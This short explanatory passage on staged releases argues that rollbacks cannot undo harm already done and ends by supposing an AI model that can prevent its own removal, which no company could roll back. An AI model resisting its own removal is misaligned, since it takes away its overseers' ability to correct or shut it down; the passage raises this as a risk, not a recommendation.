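A rollback stops further harm but doesn't undo what has already happened. Restoring the sort would not bring back the money, and closing a security hole doesn't recover the records an attacker has copied. For such harms, the company has to limit what the first stage can do, for example by capping the size of payments or holding them for a day so it can still cancel them. No company could roll back an AI model that can prevent its own removal, so even a release to 1% of users might be too much.
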